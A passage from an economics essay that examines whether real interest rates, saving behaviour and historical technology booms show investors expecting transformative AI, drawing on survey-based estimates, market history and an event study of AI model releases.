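A better test compares interest rates with the growth people expected at the time. Chow and colleagues used Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters, which cover 89 countries over about 30 years and include ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation. They measured the ten-year real rate using inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries, and for a much larger group they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds.

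They then estimated how much higher the real rate tends to be when expected growth is one percentage point higher. In the simplest version of the theory, this number is θ in the Ramsey rule. The table gives their estimates from November 2023, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate more than twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
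|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

Every estimate is positive, as the theory predicts. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes in real rates more than those based on levels, because levels are hard to measure accurately. Changes in inflation-linked yields give an average estimate of 0.56, near the bottom of the usual range for θ. Chow and colleagues don't place much weight on the exact figure, and other methods give very different ones. For example, Best and colleagues (2020) studied how borrowers respond when mortgage rates jump at certain loan sizes, and their estimate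 is equivalent to a θ of 10.

Expected growth explains only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates, and about a quarter of the variation in the levels of inflation-linked yields. The standard errors may also be too small. They account for rates persisting from one survey to the next, but the paper doesn't mention adjusting for the fact that bond yields in different countries usually move together.

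The adjustment for default risk is another weakness. Chow and colleagues want a risk-free rate, so they estimate the yearly probability that each government will default and subtract it from the yield. They take this probability from the price of default insurance, assuming that lenders recover 60 percent of their money after a default. If insurance costs 1 percent of the loan a year, the implied probability of default is about 2.5 percent a year. But a lender who faces that risk and loses only 40 percent in a default needs just 1 percent a year in compensation, so subtracting 2.5 percent takes off too much. A country in trouble has both a higher default risk and worse growth prospects, so the mistake could make the measured rate fall whenever expected growth does and create part of the link between them. Chow and colleagues report that their results stay significant and keep their direction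 when they subtract the insurance cost instead, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

### What the estimates imply about 30 percent growth

If expected growth rose from 2 to 30 percent, an estimate of 0.56 would imply a real rate about 16 points higher. The smallest estimate in the table implies a rise of 5 points, which would still be easy to see in the bond market, and the largest implies a rise of 28.

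These figures assume that the relationship holds far outside the range of the data. Chow and colleagues left out any case where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, to avoid distortions from volatile periods, though they say including them makes little difference. A jump to 30 percent growth would be 56 times the largest change they kept. It would also make people nearly 14 times richer within ten years, and nothing in the survey data shows how quickly a dollar loses its value for people whose income grows that fast.

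The estimates are also misleading when the boom is uncertain. Suppose forecasters see a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth over the next decade and otherwise expect 2 percent. Their average forecast is 4.8 percent, and an estimate of 0.56 would imply a ten-year real rate 1.6 points higher. With θ at 0.56, the standard model gives a rise of only 0.8 points, because a future in which people are very rich has little effect on what they will pay for a bond. The historical estimates come from small changes in fairly confident forecasts, so applying them to a small chance of an enormous change overstates the rise in yields.

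### Whether growth causes the higher rates

The estimates would be positive even if growth had no effect on interest rates, as long as something else moved both in the same direction. Rogoff (2024) recalls that economist Larry Summers blamed the low interest rates and slow growth of the 2010s on too little spending worldwide. If Summers was right, people's wish to spread their spending over time may have had little to do with the low rates. Forecasters may also look at bond yields before they make their growth forecasts.

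To deal with this, Chow and colleagues planned to use a measure of shocks from new patents, taken from an earlier study by Kogan and colleagues. News of a valuable invention raises expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates, so if real rates rise after such news, growth is probably the cause. Their 2023 draft describes this test but gives no results, and marks the section "In progress". The draft's abstract nevertheless states that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates, as does the abstract of a later draft, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). The evidence in the 2023 draft supports a weaker claim, that growth expectations and long-term real rates tend to rise and fall together.

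Individual episodes can only illustrate the link. Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter *The Overshoot*, points out that real rates rose during the American productivity boom of the 1990s. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent case. Between 2023 and early 2026, American forecasters raised their ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.8 percent, and the real rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent. The real rate rose more than the estimates in the table would predict, but this is evidence of what forecasters think, not of how investors behave.

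### Why other economists find a weak link

In *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015) studied data from several countries going back to the nineteenth century. They concluded that the link between trend growth and the equilibrium (or natural) real rate is "much more tenuous than widely believed". Borio and colleagues (2017), Lunsford and West (2019), and Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) also found a weak or negative link in long runs of historical data.

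The groups disagree partly because they studied different interest rates. Hamilton and colleagues studied the Federal Reserve's overnight rate. In some years of their data, the Fed slowed the economy by raising this rate. A study that combines the effects of such increases with more gradual changes in expected growth can find no link between growth and interest rates, or even a negative one.

Chow and colleagues also criticise how historians of interest rates measure expected inflation. Few governments sold inflation-linked bonds before the 1980s, so researchers usually estimate real rates by subtracting a forecast based on past inflation. In September 2023, American inflation over the past year was 3.7 percent, and Chow and colleagues say a simple statistical model would have predicted the same for the coming year. Professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. A one-year bond yielding 5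 percent therefore had a real yield of 1.3 percent using the model's forecast and 2.3 percent using the professionals' forecast. Errors of this size can easily hide the effect of a one-point change in expected growth. But noise usually hides a link without reversing it, so the criticism explains the weak results better than the negative ones.

Better measurement does not remove the problem entirely either. When Chow and colleagues used long-term rates and forecast inflation for the larger group of countries, the estimate in levels was only 0.19, and expected growth explained 1 percent of the variation. They attribute this to inflation and default risk in emerging markets, which are hard to measure. That is plausible, since the estimates for the same group rise above 0.8 for five-year changes, where short-lived errors matter less.

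Capital also moves between countries. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that fast global growth from AI could raise interest rates everywhere, even in a Europe that adopted AI slowly and did not grow faster itself. By the same reasoning, a small country's interest rate depends more on the world's growth than on its own, so comparisons between countries will understate the effect of a global boom on rates. Global data are limited, because there is only one world economy and its real rates and growth have followed a few long waves since records began.

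The longest records seem to contradict the theory. Schmelzing (2019) used old government bonds to estimate real rates and found that they fell steadily over the centuries, even though the industrial revolution made growth roughly ten times faster. Chow and colleagues suspect that much of the fall reflects safer borrowers, because real rates in Schmelzing's data jump during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to fear default. People may also have become more patient. If growth rose from 0.2 to 2 percent a year, an estimate of 0.56 would predict a rise of just one percentage point in real rates, and a larger fall in default risk could easily hide that. The industrial revolution is the closest precedent for transformative AI, but we cannot tell from its interest rates whether the theory is right.

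### People who expect to die sooner

The evidence that people save less when they expect a shorter life is more direct, because some studies compare similar people who learn different things about how long they are likely to live. Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS treatment that reached some parts of Malawi before others. Where the treatment raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment in Malawi, Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave people accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated. Those who learned that they would probably live longer than they had thought put more money into farming and livestock.

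Life expectancy can have a large effect on how much education people get. Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) studied Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell sharply, and found that each extra year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3 percent.

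Suppose a twenty-year-old who expects to live another 60 years comes to believe that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within ten years. Her life expectancy falls by about 11 years. Based on the Sri Lankan figure, that would reduce her education by more than a quarter. This is a crude extrapolation from a very different society, but it suggests that people who truly believed such a forecast would visibly change their lives.

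Most of these studies concern education, farms and livestock, while the theory is about lending. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) studied saving, which is closer to lending, and found in an American survey that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income. The link remained among people with similar risk attitudes, cognitive ability and social position. It is still a correlation, and poor health could cause both the pessimism and the low saving.

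The studies may understate the effect of extinction risk on saving, because a parent who expects to die young may still save for her children, whereas someone who expects everyone to die has no heirs to save for. They may also overstate it, because one person who saves less does not change the interest rate, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. If many people saved less, the rate would rise, which would encourage saving.

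### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

The closest precedent for a widely shared fear of extinction is the Cold War. From the early 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod compared the American private saving rate with opinion polls about the risk of nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' judgment of how close the world is to catastrophe. He later compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that people tended to save less in countries where fear of nuclear war was greater. With Bruce Russett, he also analysed a 1990 survey of 431 Americans.

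Chow and colleagues write that in the American studies greater fear went with higher saving, which would contradict their theory. This is probably a slip, since the title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article describes the opposite pattern: *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Chow and colleagues describe the evidence as tentative. Saving rates changed during the Cold War for many reasons, such as taxes, pensions and inflation, and 19 countries are too few to separate the fear of war from the other reasons people in some countries, such as Japan, save more than Americans.

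Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction, because many people might survive it, and fear of a survivable disaster can make people save more. If the studies are right that fearful people saved less, those people wanted to enjoy life while it lasted more than they wanted to prepare for the aftermath. That would somewhat support the theory, because nobody can prepare for the aftermath of extinction.

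None of these studies looked at interest rates. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) did study asset prices, using daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They concluded that investors saw only a very small risk that either side would use nuclear weapons. Finer (2021) found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Investors were therefore pricing the risk that particular cities would be destroyed while companies elsewhere survived to pay dividends.

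## How markets priced earlier transformative technologies

A new technology can take decades to change an economy. That makes it a harder test of investors' foresight than the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days and was covered in the newspapers. For the AGI question, it matters whether prices moved before a technology's effects were obvious, whether investors backed the right companies, and whether real interest rates rose.

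### Railways in Britain and America

In the mid-1830s, when railways were new, British investors put capital into them comparable, as a share of the economy, to about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls this boom "wildly speculative" but finds that it was profitable for investors.

The railway boom of the 1840s was about twice as large and ended in one of the great financial crashes. It lasted about five years, and spending totalled the equivalent of $4 to $5 trillion, or roughly a third of a year's output. Almost all of the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), Odlyzko argues that the market was inefficient, because trustworthy figures available at the time showed that demand for railway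 transport would be too low to produce the profits investors expected. *The Times* and other sceptics also warned in the autumn of 1845 that rapid building would push share prices down. Odlyzko traces the investors' mistake to the 1830s, when shares crashed after the first burst of enthusiasm but investors still came out ahead.

Investors in the 1840s were right about the technology but wrong about the profits. They paid for a national but inefficient rail network. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners would probably have done even worse, because few people then understood the flaws in the prevailing ideas about railways. This makes the investors' mistake easier to forgive, but under the efficient market hypothesis, a few well-informed people with enough money should be able to correct a price. Britain had well-informed people, but they did not stop the boom.

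American investors also paid for growth before it arrived. In the late 1840s boats still carried most of the country's freight. Yet in 1846 railroad shares sold for about 25 times their yearly dividends, against 14 times for other shares, according to *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2005). By 1857 railroad shares sold for only 6.5 times dividends, against 9.1 times for other shares. Railroad share prices fell during a decade in which the railroads more than tripled their track and took much of the passenger traffic from canal boats and river steamers. These figures are rough because few railroad shares traded regularly before 1848.

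Interest rates rose too, but probably not because lenders expected to be richer. Pástor and Veronesi cite Frederic Mishkin's finding that rates started to rise several months before the banking panic of October 1857. The gap between the yields of risky and safe corporate bonds, a sign of how much lenders fear default, was wider in 1857–59 than at any later time before the 1930s. Interest rates in Britain in the 1840s would be hard to interpret for another reason, since companies raising that much money would push rates up whatever savers expected.

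### Electricity and radio

New York had a large central power station by 1882, but productivity growth did not pick up until after 1915. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, explain part of the delay. Many factories first replaced their steam engine with a single electric motor that turned the same shafts, and the larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. An investor in 1882 who foresaw this would have had no reason to ask for a higher yield on a thirty-year bond, because it would have matured in 1912, before the gains arrived.

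Share prices responded to new technology in the 1920s, when electric power and radio were spreading quickly. Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, studied how investors valued American companies' patents between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and responded to the quality of the inventions. He concludes that innovation was an important cause of the stock market boom in the late 1920s.

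Real share prices fell by about 80 percent in the three years after the 1929 peak. If investors had overvalued technology in particular, patents should have lost more of their value than factories and machines. Nicholas finds no significant change in the value of patents relative to physical capital. This is good evidence that investors could tell better inventions from worse ones, although they may still have overpaid for everything.

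The link between inventions and share prices is weaker in an earlier case. Pástor and Veronesi quote *The Economist*, which noted that American share prices peaked relative to earnings in 1901, the year of the first transatlantic radio transmission, and had fallen 70 percent in real terms by 1920. Radio had hardly any customers in 1901, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

### Computers and the internet

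American share prices fell by almost half in 1973–74, soon after Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) attributed the fall to information technology. They argued that established companies lost value because they were unable or unwilling to adopt it, while the companies that would gain from it were not yet on the stock exchange. Some, such as Microsoft, did not yet exist. If they are right, investors foresaw the computer revolution about twenty years before it raised productivity, and this expectation lowered share prices. But oil prices quadrupled over the same months, and one crash is not enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

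The internet boom looked more like the railways. Netscape, which made an early web browser, sold shares to the public in August 1995, and Amazon followed in May 1997. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell about 75 percent to its 1996 level by October 2002. The technology still delivered productivity gains, and productivity grew fastest after the crash began. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in 2006 that labour productivity had grown by about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, 2.5 percent a year from then until 2000, and 3.5 percent a year from the end of 2000 to the end of 2003.

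Investors did less well at choosing companies. In January 2000 they valued the internet provider AOL so highly that it could offer $182 billion of its own shares for Time Warner, the world's largest media company. AOL soon declined, while Amazon became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Telephone companies laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre, much of which was still unused years later.

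Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, measured this kind of error with more than a million patents. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40 percent more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, although their profits suffered. Their explanation is that investors disagree about which companies will succeed. Suppose ten companies compete for a market worth $100 billion that only one of them can win. If each company's shareholders give it a 20 percent chance of winning, the ten companies together are valued at $200 billion. That is twice what the industry should be worth, even if every shareholder is right about the size of the market.

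### How a boom and bust can be rational

Pástor and Veronesi show that share prices can rise and crash during a technological revolution even if no investor makes a mistake. This can happen because the risk from a new technology falls on a few small companies at first and later spreads to everyone.

Suppose a small company will make a single payment to its owners in twenty years. It will pay $100 if its new technology is no better than the old one, and $673 if the technology is good enough to make profits grow by 10 percent a year. As in the paper, a safe bond earns no interest. If investors see a 10 percent chance that the technology is good, they will pay $157 for the company. They would pay only $122 if its profits were certain to grow by 1 percent a year, the average of the two growth rates weighted by their odds. The uncertainty makes the company more valuable because fast growth would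 add far more to the payment than stagnation would take away. Investors don't mind the risk because the company is a tiny part of their wealth.

Early results are good, and investors raise the chance to 50 percent. The company is now worth $386.

Other companies then start to adopt the technology, and its quality begins to determine how rich everyone will be. If it is good, people will be 6.7 times richer in twenty years, and with θ at 2 a dollar will be worth only 1/45 as much to them. The company would pay $673 if the technology is good, when people have less need for the money, and $100 if it is bad, when they are poorer and value money more. The company's value therefore falls to $112, even though investors still see a 50 percent chance that the technology is good.

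In the paper, the probability that the whole economy will adopt the technology rises gradually, so good news pushes prices up at first and the growing economy-wide risk pushes them down later. In one six-year simulation, as long as the internet boom, the value of the new companies rises fivefold and then falls by half. Older companies are exposed to the same risk, so their shares fall too, but by less.

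Investors in this model never expect a crash. The new technology spreads to the whole economy in only about 2 percent of the paper's 50,000 simulated histories. In the others, it stays small and the new companies' shares drift down a little. Historians study the 2 percent, so they see a boom and bust each time. Investors who bought shares in every new technology would have earned a fair return on average.

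Pástor and Veronesi compare the model with two American cases. In the table, beta measures how much the new companies' shares move when the rest of the market moves by 1 percent.

| | Railroads | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the new companies' shares | 58%, June 1853 to October 1857 | About 75%, March 2000 to October 2002 |
| Other shares | Fell 34% over the same period | Fell much less |
| Beta of the new companies' shares | From 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 |
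| Productivity afterwards | Output per farm worker rose more in the 1860s than in any other decade of the century | Growth in multifactor productivity rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 |

The rise in beta is the best evidence for Pástor and Veronesi's model, because it is what we would expect if a technology's risks were spreading to the whole economy, and theories of irrational enthusiasm do not usually predict it. Their adoption dates are less convincing, because they infer that the economy had fully adopted the internet by 2002 and the railroads by about 1857 partly from the peak in beta and the bottom in prices around then, which the model is meant to explain. Other events in 1857 could also have lowered prices, including an embezzlement at a large trust company, the loss of a ship carrying government gold, and a series of bank failures.

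They acknowledge that their model also leaves out the enormous investment that usually accompanies a revolution, so it cannot explain the unused fibre. They suggest that irrational enthusiasm may have played some part. They also report that Hoberg and Phillips (2006) tested the model and found strong support for it in competitive industries but not in concentrated ones, so it may fit an industry led by a handful of AI companies less well.

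Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2026) model technologies such as electricity, information technology and AI, whose benefits spread through the whole economy. In their model, share price bubbles are inevitable while the benefits are spreading, even though investors expect that the bubbles may collapse. The bubbles do collapse once the benefits start to fade. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, by contrast, prices fall because the technology is succeeding.

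If Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares could crash because investors become more confident that AI will transform the economy. Disappointment with AI would also make shares fall, so a share price index alone can't show which has happened.

So few revolutions have happened that it is hard to choose between these theories. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* tests for bubbles after 51 major innovations between 1825 and 2000, a far larger sample than the few famous cases. But people judged these innovations to be major in hindsight, and such lists rarely include exciting technologies that failed. To know how often investors correctly foresee a revolution, one would also need to count the times they expected one that never came.

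### Real interest rates during earlier revolutions

Pástor and Veronesi fix the safe interest rate at zero for simplicity, so their model can't show how bond yields would change. If the rate could move in the example above, the twenty-year yield would rise from zero to about 3.4 percent when the whole economy adopted the technology. This assumes that people are perfectly patient and that there is no growth without the technology. The change that makes the company's shares fall would therefore also raise safe yields, which is the effect Chow and colleagues expect from AI.

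Jovanovic and Rousseau report real interest rates for two earlier technological revolutions. They date the age of electricity from 1894, when the typical industry got 1 percent of its power from electricity, to 1929, and the age of information technology from 1971. Real rates were about the same in both periods, and about three percentage points higher than between 1930 and 1970. At first sight, this strongly supports the 2023 theory.

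The higher real rates in the two technological eras are weaker evidence than they look, because the years in between were unusual. Those years included the Depression, when demand for loans was low, and the 1940s, when the Federal Reserve held down Treasury yields to help pay for the war. The 1950s and 1960s also had low real rates and fast growth, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In both technological eras, productivity at first grew more slowly than in the decades just before. Investors may have expected faster growth later, but with θ at 1 they would have had to expect growth three percentage points faster to justify the gap in rates. The acceleration Bernanke described was one percentage point before 2000 and two afterwards.

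The pattern also broke down later. Information technology was still spreading when Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote in 2005, but real rates kept falling for about another fifteen years, as part of the long decline that Rachel describes. The spread of information technology was therefore not enough to keep rates high.

Earlier technologies affected growth too little to be a good test of yields. Chow and colleagues' survey data give an estimate of 0.56, which implies that one extra percentage point of growth would raise long-term real rates by just over half a point. Ordinary changes in inflation or monetary policy can easily hide a rise that small, so yields alone cannot show whether bond investors anticipated electricity or the internet.

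### The lithium in the hydrogen bomb

Chow and colleagues retell how Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium, which was then secret. He looked up the producers of lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidate materials in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. The paper he wrote about it is now lost.

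In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study from old newspapers. The United States tested its first lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb on 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo.

| Company | Metal | Two months before the test | From the test to the end of 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. | Lithium | 73% | 224% | 461% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | 10% | 49% | 64% |
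| American Smelting | Thallium | 2% | 57% | 61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | 84% | 62% |
| Dow Jones index | – | 5% | 36% | 43% |

The 461 percent rise in Lithium Corp.'s shares that Chow and colleagues report covers the whole year, including some gains before the test, and the other companies' shares did not stay flat. Even so, Lithium Corp. stands out. Its shares barely moved for several days after the explosion, when the public did not know the device was a hydrogen bomb, but by 23 March they were 48 percent above their pre-test price.

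The price reached a low of $3.50 in September 1953, ended that year at $5.125, and passed $13 only in March 1954. Alchian misremembered it as rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test.

The secret was also poorly kept. *Popular Science* speculated in 1952 that the bomb might contain lithium, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a simpler and cheaper hydrogen bomb. Some investors may have learned of lithium's role from the press. Demand for lithium in grease and ceramics was also growing quickly.

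Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, applied modern statistical methods to the end of 1953, when Alchian remembered doing his study. Lithium Corp.'s returns from the middle of November were unusually high compared with earlier that year. But the result mostly disappears if normal returns are estimated using data from after the bomb test as well, and it weakens if the comparison period ends one month earlier. On 30 November, the company reported nine-month earnings per share more than eight times those of a year earlier. People who knew about the earnings could have been buying the shares without knowing anything about the bomb.

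Newhard considers the price rise reasonable in hindsight because of the arms race that followed, in which the American stockpile grew from 1,436 warheads in 1953 to 31,255 in 1967. Lithium Corp.'s sales nearly quadrupled between 1954 and 1956, but its profit rose by less than a quarter. At the end of 1954 the company was worth about $21 million, or 71 times that year's profit, so investors may have overpaid for its shares even though they were right about lithium.

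Investors pricing AGI lack the advantages that lithium buyers had. Lithium buyers expected government orders within months or a few years, so they didn't have to hold the shares for decades to be proved right. There were only a few candidate metals and a few listed producers, and Lithium Corp. did little besides lithium, so news about the bomb was almost certain to affect its share price. Scientists, officials and suppliers also had some inside information, and the law did little to stop them trading on it. Employees of an AI company may similarly know what its next model can do some months before the public does, and that knowledge could affect share prices, but it would not reveal when AGI will arrive.

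## The rise in real yields since 2020

When Chow and colleagues made their argument in January 2023, the puzzle was why real yields were so low if AI was about to transform the economy. The thirty-year real yield has since roughly doubled, and some economists and investors cite AI as a reason.

### From below zero to about 3 percent

TIPS yields reached their lowest point during the pandemic. The ten-year yield averaged −1.07 percent in August 2021, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025). The thirty-year yield reached its low in November 2021, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The table gives monthly averages in percent, except for the last column, which comes from the Federal Reserve's daily *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

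| Maturity | Lowest month | November 2022 | January 2023 | May 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −1.07 (August 2021) | 1.52 | 1.29 | 2.04 | 2.40 |
| 30 years | −0.44 (November 2021) | 1.60 | 1.42 | 2.73 | 2.96 |

The ten-year yield kept rising and averaged 2.64 percent in September 2026 (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). The twenty-year yield averaged 2.92 percent that month (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), up from a record low of −0.76 percent (GuruFocus, *20-year Treasury Inflation-Indexed Security, Constant Maturity*, 2024). In January 2023 it was probably close to the other two yields, which were 0.13 points apart.

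Higher expected inflation does not explain the high yields on ordinary Treasuries. On 4 August the ordinary ten-year bond yielded 4.63 percent, 2.2 points more than the ten-year TIPS, and the gap at thirty years was the same. Both gaps are close to the Federal Reserve's inflation target of 2 percent.

Long-term yields have risen more than shorter ones. In January 2023, lenders wanted a real return of roughly 1.5 percent a year for the last twenty years of a thirty-year loan. By August 2026 they wanted about 3.2 percent. An investor who expected AI to transform the economy in the late 2030s would demand this kind of increase, although 3.2 percent is not an extraordinary return. But between May and September 2026, the ten-year yield rose by 0.60 percentage points and the twenty-year yield by only 0.42, which looks more like a response to inflation and the Federal Reserve than to expectations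 about the 2040s.

Real yields have risen in other countries too. The British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 percent in 2021, and Britain's ten-year real yield was still −0.2 percent at the end of 2022. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported for Reuters that by August 2026 real yields across major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade. One government's finances can't easily explain a worldwide rise, but many governments are borrowing heavily at once, which could.

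### If AI had caused all of it

The thirty-year yield has risen by 1.54 points since January 2023. If investors gave transformative AI no weight at that time and the whole rise is due to AI, the formula that turns a rise in yields into a minimum probability implies that they would now see at least a 37 percent chance of transformative AI within thirty years. On the same assumptions, the ten-year yield's rise of 1.35 points to September would imply at least a 13 percent chance within ten years.

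The formula would produce a forecast as plausible as this one from any rise of this size, whatever caused it. Starting from the 2021 low instead gives at least 64 percent within thirty years, almost exactly Cotra's 2022 estimate for 2052. That match must be a coincidence, because few bond investors were thinking about AGI in 2021 and 2022, when inflation surged and central banks raised rates. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the thirty-year yield had already made 60 percent of its rise and the ten-year yield 70 percent.

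Yields have also been this high without AI. The ten-year TIPS yield averaged 2.69 percent in June 2007. The model that Chow and colleagues used gives a real rate of 2.8 percent for an economy with no prospect of transformative AI, and the thirty-year yield has risen to about that level. If the pandemic and central banks' bond purchases made yields abnormally low in 2021, the rise since then could be a return to normal.

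The rise in real yields weakens the evidence against short timelines, even if AI had nothing to do with it. A 25 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years would add at most 2.9 points to the ten-year real yield. If investors saw such a chance at the end of 2022, when the yield was 1.6 percent, the underlying yield without that effect would have been about −1.3 percent, lower than in any month on record. In September 2026 the same assumption implied an underlying yield of about −0.2 percent, close to the actual yield in February 2020. That is possible, though there is no particular reason to believe it. A 50 percent chance within ten years is still very hard to reconcile with the market. By the 2023 post's method, it would add nearly five points, so the underlying yield would have to be below −2 percent.

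### Adding up the days with news

Market yields reflect several things, including the natural rate, r*. Christensen and Rudebusch tried to isolate r* and then find out which kind of news had moved it. Economists usually estimate r* from quarterly data on output and inflation, but six years of such data are too few to separate a lasting change from a temporary one. They instead used bond prices, which change every day.

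Christensen and Rudebusch took r* to be the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. Nobody can observe this directly, because the yield on a long bond also includes a term premium. Models of the yield curve separate the two using the way bonds of different maturities move together. Christensen and Rudebusch used four such models. Two combine ordinary Treasuries with TIPS, and the other two, TO and TOL, use only TIPS. TOL and DKW, which is one of the combined models, also correct for the fact that TIPS are harder to sell quickly. On any given day the four estimates differ by up to about a percentage point, which is as large as the rise they are meant to explain. But all of them fell to a low in 2020 or 2021 and then rose by about a point.

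Surveys of forecasters and Federal Reserve officials, which don't depend on these models, show a similar rise.

Christensen and Rudebusch then listed the days on which investors got news about government deficits or AI. The fiscal list has 52 dates from 2020 to 2025, including official cost estimates of bills, surprise deals in Congress and the Georgia Senate runoff of January 2021. The AI list has 26 dates, from the launch of ChatGPT to that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and follows the release dates that Andrews and Farboodi chose. For each date, Christensen and Rudebusch measured the change in r* over the three trading days centred on it. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released on Thursday 7 August 2025, that is the change from Tuesday's close to Friday's. They then added up the changes in each group. If AI news had driven r* up, the changes around the AI dates should add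 up to a large part of the rise.

They did the same for meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. In standard theory a central bank can't change the natural rate, but Hillenbrand (2025) had found that almost all of the fall in long-term yields from 1989 to 2021 happened in three-day windows around these meetings, perhaps because investors use the meetings to rethink where rates are heading. If so, investors might also wait for a meeting before acting on what they know about deficits or AI.

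The table shows the results in basis points, from each estimate's low point to 30 September 2025.

| Estimate of r* | Total rise | Around fiscal news | Around AI releases | Around Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR (Treasuries and TIPS) | 96 | 17 | −27 | −31 |
| DKW (Treasuries, TIPS and surveys) | 147 | 34 | −35 | −39 |
| TO (TIPS only) | 123 | 18 | −26 | −16 |
| TOL (TIPS only, corrected for liquidity) | 100 | 21 | −23 | −6 |
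| Average | 116 | 23 | −28 | −23 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in real yields, while yields fell around AI releases and Fed meetings. Ignoring a few overlapping windows, yields must have risen about 144 basis points on the other days, which is more than the whole rise. Hillenbrand's pattern held for r* until 2019 and then broke down. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in r* a puzzle.

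The fall in r* around AI releases is better established than the rise around fiscal news, but neither is certain. The fiscal effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For AI, three of the four estimates are significant at the loosest conventional level, and only one at the usual stricter level. Actual yields fell more than r* around AI releases. The ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day over the 75 days in the AI windows, or nearly a percentage point in total. Most of that fall was therefore in something other than r*, such as the term premium or the rates investors expected over the next five years.

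The method has limits, several of which Christensen and Rudebusch state. The sample is short, the list of events may be wrong, and all the estimates of r* are imprecise. Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately counted many fiscal events, so they may overstate the effect of deficits. Investors may also learn about AI gradually, through earnings calls, rumours and using the technology, rather than from model releases, and a three-day window around a release would miss this. This seems to me the most serious limit for the AGI question, because a release moves prices only if it differs from what investors expected, and most of these releases had been expected for weeks.

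The study also covers only the period up to September 2025, when the thirty-year yield was 2.49 percent, so it cannot explain the rise in 2026. The 2023 argument also concerns more than r*. The thirty-year yield rose almost three percentage points from its low to September 2025, while r* rose little more than one. A higher term premium would raise the thirty-year yield but not these estimates of r*.

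### Government debt and the borrowing of technology companies

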